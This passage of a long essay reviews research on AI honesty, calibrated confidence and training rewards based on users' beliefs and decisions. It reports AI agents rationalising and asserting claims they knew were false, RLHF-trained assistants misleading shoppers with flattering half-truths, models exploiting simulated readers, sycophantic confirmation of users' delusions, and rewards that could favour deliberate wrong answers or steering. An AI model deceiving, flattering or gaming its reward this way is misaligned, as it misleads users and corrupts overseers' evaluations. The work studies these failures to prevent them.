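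*Trilemma* (2026) tested AI agents in situations where honesty, confidentiality and finishing the task conflicted, and its results are less reassuring. Of 20 agents that recognised a claim as false in their reasoning and still made it, 18 first argued their doubts away, and 12 of those ended up treating the claim as true. Adding a sentence that asked for honesty only reduced the number of false claims from 30 to 28, and the number made without first acknowledging that they were false rose from 9 to 16.

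Together, the studies suggest that the effect of reasoning depends on the goal the model reasons about. Liu and colleagues noticed that the Llama and Mixtral models' reasoning focused on helping the tourist. Reasoning about whether to deceive someone may well have the opposite effect. For a tester, the *Trilemma* result is the most troubling, because a model that has convinced itself of a falsehood no longer looks as if it is lying.

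### A cautious display for novices

People can also learn well from an inaccurate probability. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports a November 2026 experiment in which 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 images and learned the right answer after each. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI system's prediction after each. Finally, they judged 180 images with neither answers nor AI.

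The system classified about 94% of the images correctly, and the participants knew this. Each of three groups saw its predictions in a different form. The original probabilities were too cautious for such an accurate system, because it had learned to imitate human judgments. A corrected version matched the system's real accuracy and was therefore nearly certain about most images. The last group saw only "blast" or "non-blast". Calibration error here is the component of the Brier score described earlier, and lower is better:

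| Display | Calibration error of the display | Novices' error at first | Novices' error later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, cautious probabilities | 0.036 | 0.063 | 0.041 |
| Corrected, more certain probabilities | 0.005 | 0.062 | about the same |
| Category only | – | 0.067 | about the same |

Only the display that understated the system's certainty improved the novices' calibration. At the start, they classified about 70% of the images correctly, but almost half their answers were either 10% or lower or 90% or higher. Such extreme answers were too confident for their accuracy, though a system that is right 94% of the time can justify them. The cautious display showed the novices a level of confidence that suited their own ability.

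The novices who saw the cautious display do not seem to have learned which cells deserved more confidence. Their accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points, compared with about 3 in the other groups, and the groups did not clearly differ in how well they told the two kinds of cell apart. Mostly, their answers had become less extreme overall. On the paper's fitted averages, when they answered "90%", the true chance was roughly 68% at first and 77% at the end, so they were still overconfident.

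The experiment measured learning, not decisions made with the AI present. A doctor who uses the system while deciding about a patient needs to know how reliable it is. If it shows 75% confidence for a cell when such predictions are right 95% of the time, a doctor who would act only above 90% will wrongly wait. The paper cites earlier research in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI adviser expressed more certainty than it should have. Participants were recruited online and learned a single task with one AI system. They were tested in the same session, so it is unclear whether the improvement lasts.

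The paper rejects covertly misreporting a model's certainty. It recommends keeping the calibrated probability available and labelling any version adjusted for teaching. It did not test whether a labelled display would teach as well as a covert one.

### When a simplification is safe

These cases suggest a test. Suppose the evidence supports a probability p, and a simplified statement leads the user to believe q. As the link between scoring rules and decisions showed, the error changes her choice only if her threshold c lies between p and q. The expected loss is then:

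Loss = stakes × |c − p|

The stakes are how much the advantage of one action over the other changes as the probability goes from 0 to 1. For the marquee, the stakes are $2,000, so the loss is 2,000 × |0.10 − 0.05| = $100, as before.

A simplification is safe if it meets two conditions:

- The error crosses no threshold in any decision the user is likely to face.
- The user can find out that it is a simplification.

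The first condition restates Elgin's "negligible for the purpose at hand" in decision-theoretic terms. The second is necessary because no speaker can foresee every purpose. A user who knows that a statement is approximate can ask for the exact version when she faces a new decision. She might know this from a convention, as when people round the time, from a label such as "roughly speaking", or from an honest answer when she asks how sure the assistant is.

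Rounding is usually acceptable by this standard. If the assistant's evidence supported 0.58 and it said "about 60%", the rounding would cross none of the car buyer's thresholds at 0.067, 0.25 and 0.8. If she had no option to inspect the car, rounding 0.27 to "one in five" would cross the threshold at 0.25 and lead her to buy. But the loss would be only 4,000 × 0.02 = $80, because the true probability is close to the threshold. Small errors cause little loss even when they change a decision, unless the stakes are very large.

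Reply C meets the first condition if the buyer can only buy or walk away. It fails if she can also get a $200 inspection, because the reply takes her past the 0.8 threshold. At a probability of 0.6, an inspection is worth paying for if it costs less than $400. Reply C is therefore harmless if every garage charges more than that and harmful if one charges less, and the assistant may not know what garages charge.

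The overstatement also fails the other condition. "The gearbox is faulty" sounds like a finding and leaves out the 40% chance that the gearbox is sound. The buyer could learn this by asking how sure the assistant is, if it answers honestly, but the wording gives her no reason to ask.

A better simplification is "I'd treat it as faulty unless a mechanic says otherwise." This is just as easy to follow, contains no number, and doesn't misstate the evidence. It would lead her to walk away if she couldn't get an inspection and to pay for one if she could. GPT-4's record in the mushroom game also suggests that a speaker who looks for a useful truth can often find one.

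### Decisions the speaker did not foresee

The set of decisions a user is "likely to face" is larger than it seems during the conversation, partly because she may reuse the belief. Suppose she walks away from the car and the seller then offers a discount. At a 0.6 chance of a fault, buying has an expected payoff of −$1,400, so she should accept any discount above $1,400. If reply C has made her certain of a fault, she will hold out for more than $3,000. She would then turn down a $2,000 discount that gives her an expected gain of $600, even if no inspection is available.

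In 2021 simulations by Sumers and colleagues, a helpful speaker told the truth more often when it considered choices beyond the current one. Each choice was among three of nine objects, which can form 84 different sets. A speaker that tried to improve only the current choice told the truth 36% of the time. Its listeners averaged 1.28 points in that choice, but only 0.52 when they relied on the same message across all 84 sets, slightly less than the 0.54 they would have averaged with a randomly chosen true message. When the speaker took all nine objects into account, it told the truth 53% of the time, and the average across all the sets rose to 0.95.

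These simulated speakers sometimes sent messages that were not their best. When they always sent the best one, the speaker that considered only the current choice averaged 0.71 over all the sets, better than random truths. The speaker that planned for all nine objects scored 1.28 and told only the truth. False messages can therefore do better than randomly chosen true ones, but the best message for many decisions was true. This holds for speakers that care about the value of every possible pick. An otherwise similar speaker that cared only about steering the listener to the single best object still sent false messages half the time.

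The buyer may also repeat the statement to a friend who can repair gearboxes himself, so that a faulty one would leave him $300 worse off instead of $3,000. His threshold is 1,000/1,300, or about 0.77. He should buy at the 0.6 probability that the evidence supports, because his expected gain is $220. But if he hears that "the gearbox is faulty", he won't. He never spoke to the assistant, so he can't ask how sure it was. Similarly, a reader may repeat a summary that omits a study's qualifications to someone who has not seen the study.

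Finally, the buyer may learn that many of the gearboxes the assistant called faulty were sound, and she will then trust the word less. Suppose the assistant says "faulty" about two kinds of car: two-thirds have a 0.6 chance of a fault, and the rest are certain to have one. A buyer who has learned this will take "faulty" to mean a probability of about 0.73 and will pay $200 to inspect every such car. With separate wording for the two kinds, she would have inspected only the uncertain ones. She is no longer deceived, but the overstatement still costs her an average of $67 per car because she can't tell from "faulty" which gearboxes the assistant is sure about.

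## Training models on users' beliefs and outcomes

A developer who can score a user's belief or decision can also train a model to improve the score, as Abdulhai and colleagues did with belief misalignment. Two other methods apply the idea more widely. Linguistic calibration rewards a model when readers of its text make accurate forecasts. In hindsight simulation, people rate advice only after they have seen how it turned out.

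### Rewarding a reader's forecast

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, call a model linguistically calibrated for a reader if its text lets that reader make calibrated forecasts on related questions. The same text can therefore be calibrated for one reader but not another.

Ideally, the reward would be the payoff from users' real decisions, but developers can rarely observe these payoffs or trace them back to a passage. Band and colleagues use trivia questions with known answers instead. Each round of training has five steps:

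1. Take a question and its answer, such as which classic book has a boy hiding in a ship's barrel of apples (*Treasure Island*).
2. Turn the question into a request for a paragraph on the topic.
3. Have the model write the paragraph.
4. Have a reader answer the original question from the paragraph, with a probability for each possible answer.
5. Reward the model with the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer.

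For the apple barrel, the trained model gave *Treasure Island* a 75% chance, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%, *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* 5% and other books 5%. *Treasure Island* is correct, so if the reader adopts these probabilities, the model scores ln 0.75, or −0.29. Naming *Treasure Island* with certainty would have scored 0, the maximum, but naming a wrong book with certainty would have scored minus infinity. Because the log score is strictly proper, the model scores highest on average when the reader's probabilities match the evidence. If the question were whether the car's gearbox is faulty, reply A would therefore score higher on average than silence or either of the other replies.

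The training has two stages because reinforcement learning can't reinforce expressions of doubt that the model never produces. In the first stage, the researchers sample many paragraphs on the same topic from the model. A second language model merges them into one paragraph, with confidence statements that reflect how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the samples name the same band, for example, the merged paragraph expresses about 90% confidence in it. The original model then learns to write such paragraphs directly. The second stage is reinforcement learning with the reader's log score.

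Asking people to read every paragraph would be too slow, so two small language models act as the reader. One lists the possible answers in the paragraph, and the other gives each a probability. These probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so the model being trained could get a higher reward by making the reader confident of every answer. Band and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty when the total differs from 1. Another penalty keeps the model close to its version from the first stage of training, which limits how far it can exploit the reader's flaws.

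### Comparison with training for factual accuracy

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B this way and compared it with a version trained by reinforcement learning to include the correct answer in its paragraph. Calibration error here is the average gap between the reader's confidence in their top answer and how often that answer is right. Murphy's version squares the gap. In the last row, the test checks each claim in a biography instead of a reader's answer.

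| Test | Accuracy: factuality training | Accuracy: linguistic calibration | Calibration error: factuality training | Calibration error: linguistic calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, human readers | 59.6% | 60.1% | 0.404 | 0.116 |
| Trivia, simulated readers | 63.3% | 64.7% | 0.367 | 0.108 |
| Science exam questions, simulated readers | 56.1% | 56.9% | 0.439 | 0.213 |
| Biomedical questions, simulated readers | 38.0% | 38.9% | 0.620 | 0.342 |
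| Biographies, claim by claim | 39.9% | 46.8% | 0.601 | 0.266 |

The model was trained only on trivia, so the last three rows show how well the training transfers to other material. It kept its advantage on every test, but its calibration error doubled on science questions and tripled on biomedical ones. Its accuracy on biographies was higher partly because it made vaguer claims, which are easier to get right.

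The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit. The factuality-trained model states everything as fact, and the researchers told readers to ignore what they already knew, so its calibration error is almost exactly its error rate. With human readers, 40.4% of answers were wrong and the calibration error was 0.404. Expressing any sensible doubt would reduce that error a lot. The first training stage alone brought it down to 0.163. Reinforcement learning then lowered it to 0.116, but the 95% ranges for the two stages overlap. The larger simulated test gives clearer evidence that the second stage helps, since calibration error there fell from 0.166 to 0.108.

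Good calibration also doesn't replace knowledge. Simulated readers of GPT-4's paragraphs had a higher calibration error (0.220) but got 78% of the trivia questions right.

### Rewarding the model's own stated confidence

Much of the later work leaves out the reader. The model answers a question, states how likely its answer is to be right, and earns a reward for both. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use this formula:

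Reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If an answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer it assigns the highest probability and reporting its real confidence.

The same formula can reward deliberate mistakes if the log score replaces the squared error. The expected reward becomes p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative when p is below about 0.65. A model that is 60% sure earns −0.07 on average from an honest attempt, but it could earn 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Linguistic calibration can use the log score safely because the reader has to answer a question that the model did not choose.

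Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions with some of the supporting evidence removed. Their reward produced a calibration error of 0.03 and accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 0.37 and 63.0% for a reward based only on correct answers. On six other sets of questions, the error averaged 0.21 with their reward, 0.46 with the correctness reward and 0.40 before any training. The improvement carried over to these questions, but 0.21 is still a large error, and the model sometimes expressed high confidence in several contradictory answers. Similarly, in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), a model trained with a Brier reward had a calibration error of 15.7% on the kind of trivia it had trained on and 33.3% on school mathematics.

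In the study by Damani and colleagues, a separate model that estimates whether each answer is right did nearly as well, with errors of 0.07 on the training task and 0.24 elsewhere. It is therefore uncertain how much the new reward adds. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls for comparing the two approaches with the same data, model and computing power.

Other researchers have extended the approach to longer texts and real events. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, train models to attach a confidence score to each statement in a long answer. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains forecasting agents on the outcomes of events, mainly with the Brier score. It notes that the log score is no longer exactly proper if a minimum probability is set to keep the penalty finite. *How Proper Scoring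 Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares several scores as rewards on 965 new questions. Every trained model did better than the untrained one. Training on the Brier score or the log score gave the best result on that same score, and training on the log score also gave the lowest calibration error.

These methods reward a model when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, which is close to narrow honesty applied to degrees of belief. The reward doesn't depend on how readers interpret the number or whether the surrounding text misleads them. Linguistic calibration instead bases the reward on the belief the reader ends up with. The two rewards agree if readers take the number at face value.

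Suppose instead that car buyers assume every risk is half what the assistant states, and that the assistant's evidence supports a 40% chance of a fault. A reward for stated confidence favours saying "40%", which leads buyers to believe the chance is 20%. A reward for the buyer's belief favours saying "80%", which leads them to the correct 40% but misreports what the assistant believes. So far this conflict is hypothetical. Many of the confidence statements in the study by Band and colleagues were plain percentages, which leave readers little room for interpretation.

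### Rewarding a person's decision

A reward can also depend on what the listener does. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had a simulated listener accept or reject each answer according to how confident it sounded. Accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one ranked highest, rejecting a right answer ranked lower, and accepting a wrong one ranked lowest. In a test with people, listeners accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model, with no significant drop in the number of right answers they accepted. The model hedged more when it was unsure, and used more detail or an authoritative tone when it was right.

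In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated listener on 21,263 real decisions. Volunteers judged whether short social media posts came from a person or an AI model. Each post came with hints that began "Look for" but gave no verdict. The simulated listener learned to predict how people will choose, given a post and its hints. The researchers then trained a Qwen 3.6 model to write hints, using the logarithm of the predicted chance of a correct choice as its reward.

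In the final experiment, 1,277 people judged new posts:

| Hints shown | Estimated share of correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2% |
| From the untrained model | 51.2% |
| From a model trained on decisions by a language model | 55.2% |
| From a model trained on decisions by people | 63.8% |

Another version was trained on people's preferences between hints. People preferred its hints to those of untrained models in 62.2% of comparisons, but their accuracy with them was no higher than the 55.2% in the table. The method also worked on a second task, guessing a US politician's party from a speech, where accuracy rose from 50.7% without hints to 61.7% with them.

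The simulated decisions were a poor substitute for real ones because the language model's accuracy hardly depended on the hints. The model judged 76.4% of posts correctly, while people given the same hints judged 51.3% correctly. The simulated listeners described earlier had the same weakness.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

Ordinary RLHF collects ratings straight after a conversation, so raters must predict how the advice will turn out, and their predictions depend on what the assistant has just told them. Suppose the car buyer can't get an inspection and rates the assistant before she decides. After reply B, "it passed its last inspection", she puts the chance of a fault at 5%, plans to buy and expects to gain $800. After reply A, "about 60% likely to be faulty", she plans to walk away and expects to gain nothing. She will probably prefer reply B, even though buying the car has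 an expected loss of $1,400 given the assistant's evidence. Training on such ratings rewards false optimism, which would help to explain why paltering increased after RLHF.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose collecting the ratings later. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and letting people suffer bad ones would be unethical, so a language model simulates them:

1. A simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy, if anything.
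2. A "world model", which is a language model that predicts events, works out the result of the decision.
3. The customer learns the result and compares the service with that of another assistant.
4. The assistant trains on these comparisons, using standard RLHF methods.

The incentive disappears because the world model can predict the result without seeing the conversation. The assistant's words can still change what the customer expects and buys, but not how well the product performs. The world model may make mistakes, but describing the same product more flatteringly doesn't make them more favourable.

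The researchers tested this in a simulated shop like the one in their study of paltering. Only the assistant knows which products have the feature a customer needs. Buying nothing has a payoff of 0, and buying an unsuitable product has a payoff of −1. The payoff for buying a suitable product is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best choice has a payoff of 1. Under "partial hindsight", the customer learns only whether the chosen product meets the requirement.

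Llama 2 trained by ordinary RLHF received an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 from simulated customers, on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average payoff was −0.71. When it was trained with partial hindsight instead, the rating was lower, at 0.41, and the payoff was higher, at 0.18.

### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of Llama 3 8B. Participants rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could then return the product. The researchers also measured how often they regretted their decision (the regret rate).

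| | Ordinary RLHF | Hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average payoff | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People who used the RLHF assistant would on average have done better to leave the shop without buying anything, but a developer who saw only the first row would conclude that the two assistants were equally good. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with payoffs for the hindsight-trained assistant but not for the RLHF assistant.

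Random assignment makes this good evidence that the change in training caused the difference. The size of the effect is less certain because the study used only ten shopping scenarios, participants chose from a few questions with prewritten replies, and nobody spent their own money. There is also some evidence that the improvement transfers beyond shopping. After training only on the shop, the hindsight-trained model averaged 0.50 on a general hallucination test, compared with 0.43 after ordinary RLHF and 0.44 before either kind of training.

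### Flaws in the simulated reader or world

A model trained against a simulator may learn to exploit the simulator's errors instead of helping people. Shu and colleagues observed signs of this. Their simulator predicted that people would judge 71.2% of posts correctly with hints from the model trained against it, but the actual figure was 63.7%. For hints from three other training methods, its predictions were accurate or too low. The real improvement was still large, so only part of the predicted gain came from exploiting the simulator's errors.

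Before training began, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found a different flaw: their simulated listener often failed to follow instructions to ignore its own knowledge and judge only how confident an answer sounded. They had to remove the answers from the text before showing it to the listener. Linguistic calibration shows little sign that training exploited the simulated readers on trivia, where human readers had a calibration error of 0.116 and simulated readers 0.108.

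Hindsight simulation could train an assistant to encourage the wrong choices. If the world model wrongly predicts that one make of car is reliable, the assistant can get more reward by steering buyers towards it, even while describing every car accurately. This failure is plausible, but the published tests have not shown it. Liang and colleagues did test a weaker world model, the assistant's own underlying model. The average payoff was 0.12 instead of 0.18, still far better than with immediate ratings.

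### Slow and uncertain outcomes

In the simulated shop, a product either has the feature or lacks it, and the customer finds out at once, but the results of medical treatment or a pension plan may take years to appear. Liang and colleagues prove that ratings become more reliable as the rater sees more of the future. If each step into the future counts γ times as much as the one before, the error from stopping after N steps is at most γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ) times the range of possible payoffs in one step. With γ = 0.9, the maximum error is about 3.1 times that range after ten steps and 0.05 times after fifty. They also acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

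Training on comparisons can also favour bad advice when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a car has a 40% chance of a fault and no inspection is available. Buying has an expected payoff of −$600, so walking away is better. But the car is sound in 60% of simulated outcomes, so a rater who sees one outcome at a time will prefer the assistant that said "buy" in 60% of comparisons. Training would then favour "buy" because each comparison records which advice did better but not by how much. Averaging the payoffs over many simulated outcomes would avoid this. The shop experiment could not reveal the problem because its outcomes involved no chance.

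### Questions that leave something out

A reward misses errors that it doesn't measure, as one of Liang and colleagues' examples shows. A customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers have them, one at $950 and one at $770. After training with partial hindsight, the assistant said that the $950 dishwasher was the only suitable one. The customer bought it and learned that it met the requirement, but never learned about the cheaper one. Checking the assistant's statements would have caught the false claim, but the outcome shown to the customer didn't reveal it.

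Linguistic calibration can fail in the same way. If the training question about the car is whether it passed its last inspection, reply B gets the full reward and reply A may get less than silence would. Band and colleagues acknowledge that trivia questions are a rough stand-in for the questions people face in real decisions. *From General to Targeted Rewards* (2025) bases the reward for a long answer on the share of preset questions that a reader model can answer from it, so it also gives no credit for important facts that those questions don't cover. Rewards for factual accuracy have a related weakness. According to *Only Say What You Know* (2026), one such reward includes terms for detail and relevance because the model might otherwise learn to give very short answers.

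### Informing or steering

A reward for correct decisions doesn't distinguish between giving people better evidence and pushing them towards the right answer. For example, one AI-written social media post contained the words "pumped but pretty nervous too". A hint could accurately describe this as a neatly balanced contrast, which suggests an AI author, or as informal emotional language, which suggests a human one. After the model was trained on people's decisions, 81.4% of its hints for AI-written posts pointed to features that people associate with AI, compared with less than 40% for every other method. Readers may have learned what to look for, or they may have inferred the model's verdict from its choice of hints.

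The form of the reward affects how strongly the model steers readers toward one answer. Suppose the model assigns an 80% probability to a post being written by an AI. If the reward is the share of readers who choose correctly, the model's expected reward is highest when every reader answers "AI". Under the log reward that Shu and colleagues used, it is highest when 80% of readers answer "AI". The first reward leads to better decisions, but the readers' choices don't reflect the model's uncertainty.

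The same tools can also serve other goals. Shu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Li and Yin, who used a model of people's behaviour to alter explanations to steer people towards particular decisions. The method could be made to serve a seller just by replacing the correct answer in the reward with the one the seller prefers.

No published result settles whether the trained hints inform people or steer them, but two tests would help. Researchers could remove the hints and see whether people judge new posts better than before, as the blood-cell experiment did with its novices. They could also test people on posts that the model misjudges. People who have learned to weigh the evidence should sometimes notice the model's mistakes, while people who only follow the hints will repeat them.

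## Whether good decisions can be the only standard

When a developer rewards a model for its users' correct choices, as in the experiment with hints, the reward doesn't depend on how users reach those choices. One could go further and make good decisions the only standard, so that an assistant counts as honest if the people who rely on it decide well. This standard would count misleading truths as dishonest and excuse harmless rounding, but it would also excuse some plain lies.

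### Lies that lead to the right choice

Suppose again that the car buyer can't get an inspection. On the assistant's evidence she should walk away, and she will if she believes the probability of a fault is above 0.25. Telling her "The gearbox is faulty" would make her walk away, but so would inventing a fraud conviction for the seller. A tester who scores only her decision has to give the invention the same mark as the accurate answer, "about 60%".

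Philosophers have met this problem in epistemic consequentialism, the view that whether a belief is justified or rational depends only on the value of its consequences. Most supporters measure that value in accurate beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* gives an example from Richard Fumerton. Someone with no evidence that God exists believes it anyway because this improves his chance of a large grant from a religious organisation. The grant lets him learn many other truths, so he gains true beliefs overall, but his belief in God still seems irrational.

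An assistant could make a similar trade on a user's behalf. Suppose it tells the buyer that the gearbox is certainly faulty, to alarm her into reading a guide to used cars. If the evidence supports a probability of 0.6, this makes her expected Brier score for the gearbox 0.16 worse than an accurate report would. If the guide improves her scores on four other beliefs by 0.1 each, her total still improves by 0.24. So a lie can improve a user's total score even under a proper scoring rule, if the tester adds up the scores for different beliefs.

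One response is to limit which consequences count. In Isaac Levi's theory of scientific acceptance, a scientist should ignore what accepting a hypothesis will lead to later, even if accepting a worse one would open up a valuable research project. A tester could similarly score each statement only by its effect on the belief it is about. That rules out the trade with the guide, but reply B would still pass, because "it passed its last inspection" is about an inspection, while the harm is to her belief about the gearbox. A better limit is that no belief relevant to her decision may end up further from the evidence than a plain report would have left it. Replies B and C both fail this test, and no gain elsewhere can make up for that.

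The other reply is to accept such trades and explain why they seem wrong. For assistants, part of the explanation is that a lie usually affects more than one decision, since users reuse and repeat what they hear. This makes most helpful lies bad policy, but it doesn't show that all of them are.

Epistemic paternalism is a milder practice. Alvin Goldman introduced the term in 1991 for controlling what people learn, without asking them, so that they end up with better beliefs. A judge does this by keeping a defendant's earlier convictions from the jury because jurors might give them too much weight. Whether this improves beliefs is an empirical question. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman later compared legal systems by how accurate their verdicts are likely to be, and concluded that civil-law systems, which have fewer such exclusions and use trained judges, do better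 than common-law ones.

Courts also publish their rules of evidence, so jurors can know that the judge may be withholding something, whereas a lie works only if the listener doesn't know about it. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, defines deception as trying to create false beliefs that a person hasn't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. Someone who asks an assistant to give her meeting times ten minutes early has consented to a false belief about the time, but the car buyer hasn't consented to any false belief. This consent test is harder to apply to a person who would refuse a lie beforehand but be grateful for it afterwards.

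### Whose payoffs

Calculating decision value also requires someone to supply the payoffs. Suppose the buyer likes the car's colour so much that owning it is worth an extra $500 to her, whatever the state of the gearbox. Buying is then worth $1,500 if the gearbox is sound and −$2,500 if it is faulty, and her threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.375. If the evidence supports a 0.3 chance of a fault, buying has an expected payoff of $300 for her, but a tester who leaves out the colour calculates −$200. An assistant that learns from the tester's figures would do best by telling her the chance of a fault is 40%, which makes her walk away and lose an expected gain of $300.

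In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They therefore treat an inauthentic value judgment as a harm even when the person's beliefs are accurate. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could mislead this person about which species live there, or it could press them into ranking economic needs above the forest without misstating any facts. A test that scored the decision by the assistant's own ranking would count the second conversation as a success.

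A tester could judge decisions by the user's own goals. Developers already try to leave some choices to the user. In one example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a set of rules for the company's models, a user asks whether to break up with a partner. The assistant should help the user think about what has changed, and answering "yes" breaks the rules. But few people can state their payoffs in a form a tester could use, and a long conversation may change the goals the tester wants to measure.

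Scoring beliefs over many possible decisions avoids much of the difficulty. Under a proper scoring rule, the assistant does best by leaving the buyer with a probability of 0.3, whether her threshold is 0.25 or 0.375, so nobody needs to know what she thinks of the colour. Someone still has to choose which beliefs to score and how heavily to weight each range of thresholds, but this gives them much less power than choosing what she should do.

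A tester can also ask users afterwards whether they endorse what happened. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent AI-written messages to partners or relatives and regretted it at once, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Such regret is good evidence that something went wrong. But most of the users who had acted on distorted beliefs still held those beliefs and had no reason to complain, so a lack of regret is poor evidence that all went well. A user's endorsement is therefore weak evidence unless the user knows what the assistant knew and how it chose its words.

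### One answer, many users

Users also differ in how they react to the same words. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for or against conspiracy theories in conversations with 3,996 Americans. On a belief scale from 0 to 100, the effects of the two kinds of conversation differed by an estimated 17.5 points for the quarter of participants who were hardest to move, and 39.1 points for the quarter who were easiest. People who trusted AI more moved further in either direction, and frequent users moved less.

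An assistant that tries to make a mixed audience's beliefs as accurate as possible on average can end up stating something it doesn't believe. Suppose its evidence supports a 40% chance of a fault. Half the buyers take stated risks at face value, and the other half assume the true risk is half as high. The assistant gets the best average Brier score by saying "48%", which leaves the two groups believing 48% and 24%. Compared with an honest "40%", this reduces the average squared distance from the evidence only from 0.020 to 0.016, and it gives the buyers who trusted the assistant a less accurate belief.

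Tailoring the number to each listener would remove the error in theory, but the assistant would need a reliable model of every listener. It would also be telling different people different things about the same car, which is the practice Evans and colleagues feared most. An assistant may be able to reduce the misunderstanding without changing the number by openly explaining the estimate, for example by saying "in ten cars like this one, about four would have a fault".

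An assistant's scale also makes its mistakes more serious. A human adviser who misjudges when a lie would help can mislead a few clients, and other advisers will make different mistakes, but an assistant repeats the same misjudgment to everyone who asks. Anthropic gives a related reason for a strict rule: because Claude talks with so many people, a falsehood that seems right in one conversation can damage trust in all the others.

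Goldman ranks social practices, such as rules of evidence, by their average performance over the situations where people might apply them. Applying his method to assistants would mean evaluating the policy behind a reply, including its effect on users who later learn of it. This would address the complaint that decision value is measured one user at a time. But a policy can have a good average and still serve a minority of users badly, so a tester would also have to report the results for the users who fare worst.

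### Lucky outcomes

If a tester scores decisions by how they turned out, a bad reply can score well by luck. When no inspection is available, a buyer who hears reply B buys the car and has a 40% chance of getting a sound gearbox and gaining $1,000, while a buyer who hears the accurate reply A doesn't buy and gains nothing. Over ten such cars, the chance that reply B leads to the better total result falls to about 1%, because at least eight of the ten gearboxes would have to be sound.

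Averaging outcomes over many cases reveals common harms fairly quickly, but rare ones take much longer to show up. Suppose an assistant tells people that their brakes are fine when the evidence supports a 1% chance of failure. In 100 cases, there is a 37% chance that no brakes fail, which would make the reassurance look perfect. If testers have the assistant's evidence, they can avoid the wait by scoring the decision against that evidence instead of the outcome.

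The opposite mistake is to blame a belief for an unlucky result. In another example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man has good evidence that he is an excellent judge of character. Believing this makes him overconfident about other things, and he misreads a lot of evidence as a result. His belief was still reasonable. Under reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, so neither kind of luck affects whether it is justified. But lotteries are a problem for this theory. If a lottery has 10,000 tickets and one winner, concluding that each ticket will lose produces a true belief 99.99% of the time, yet many philosophers deny that anyone is justified in believing that a particular ticket will lose.

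In a lottery, a decision measure does better than a count of true statements. If there are 10,000 tickets and one prize of $1 million, each ticket is worth $100 on average, and an owner who is certain that hers will lose might throw it away. An assistant that told every owner "your ticket will lose" would almost always be right, but the owners who threw their tickets away as a result would lose an average of $100 each.

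### What users approve of

Developers often resort to asking users whether they liked an answer. Sharma and three colleagues, a team with two members from Anthropic, examined how useful such approval is as a measure in real conversations. They had Claude models classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. A conversation had severe "reality distortion potential" if, for example, the assistant confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information. This occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048%, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it.

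Those rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, the first would mean 76,000 severe cases. The most common cause was sycophantic agreement with what the user already believed, followed by precise claims about things nobody could know. Invented facts were less common. Some users who suspected they were under surveillance received replies such as "CONFIRMED" and built further suspicions on them. A check for fabricated facts would miss many of these cases, since the false idea came from the user.

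The approval ratings came from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted distorted beliefs. The share was well below average when users had acted against their own values or taken on value judgments that weren't their own.

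Part of this contrast follows from how the researchers identified the cases. They treated regret as one sign of a distorted action, and people who regret something rarely give it a thumbs up. They also treated statements such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from satisfied users, as signs of a distorted belief. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more accurate reply, so the study doesn't show that distortion causes approval. It does show that approval can't be relied on to reveal distortion, because people don't object to a false belief they haven't noticed.

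Training on people's preferences may not correct the problem either. The researchers wrote 360 test prompts that invited unhealthy deference, sampled up to 32 replies to each, and picked the reply that scored highest on one of Anthropic's preference models, which predict what people will prefer. This model was meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but choosing by its scores did not change the share of disempowering replies much. The prompts were artificial, so the result is only weak evidence of how often the problem arises in normal use.

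### Separate penalties for lying and deceiving

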